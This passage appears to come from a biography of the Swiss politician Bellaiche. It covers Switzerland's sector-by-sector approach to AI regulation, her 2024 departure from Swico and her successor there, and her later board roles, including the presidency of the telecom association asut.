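The Federal Council chose a similar course in February 2025. It decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI but not to pursue a comprehensive AI law. It plans to change Swiss law mostly sector by sector, with general rules only where fundamental rights are at stake. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025, and the government set the end of 2026 as the deadline for a consultation draft of the legislation.

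### From Swico to asut

On 28 February 2024, four months after the election, Swico announced that Bellaiche was leaving and that its board had formed a committee to find a successor. She had decided to look for something new after about five years, and gave no more specific reason. Losing her seat may have played a part, since she had combined it with her job for most of her time at Swico, but the association had employed her before she entered the National Council and could have kept her on.

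In May Swico chose Jon Fanzun, who started on 1 August 2024. He had been general secretary of the FDP and before that a diplomat responsible for cyber policy. Swico again picked someone who knew federal politics well, though this time not a member of parliament.

Bellaiche took on several board positions instead of another post as managing director. She joined the board of the Swiss Venture Club, an association of entrepreneurs that supports small and medium-sized companies, the subject of her first economic proposals in Zurich. In 2025 the delegates of the insurer Mobiliar elected her to the board of the cooperative that owns the group.

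Her presidency of asut, which she held by May 2026, is closest to her old work. Asut's members build and run the networks on which Swico's members sell their services. Its long-standing concerns include the expansion of mobile networks, which Switzerland's strict radiation limits for antennas slow down and make more expensive. She leads asut's board, as Knöpfli did at Swico when Bellaiche was managing director there, and a managing director handles asut's daily business.
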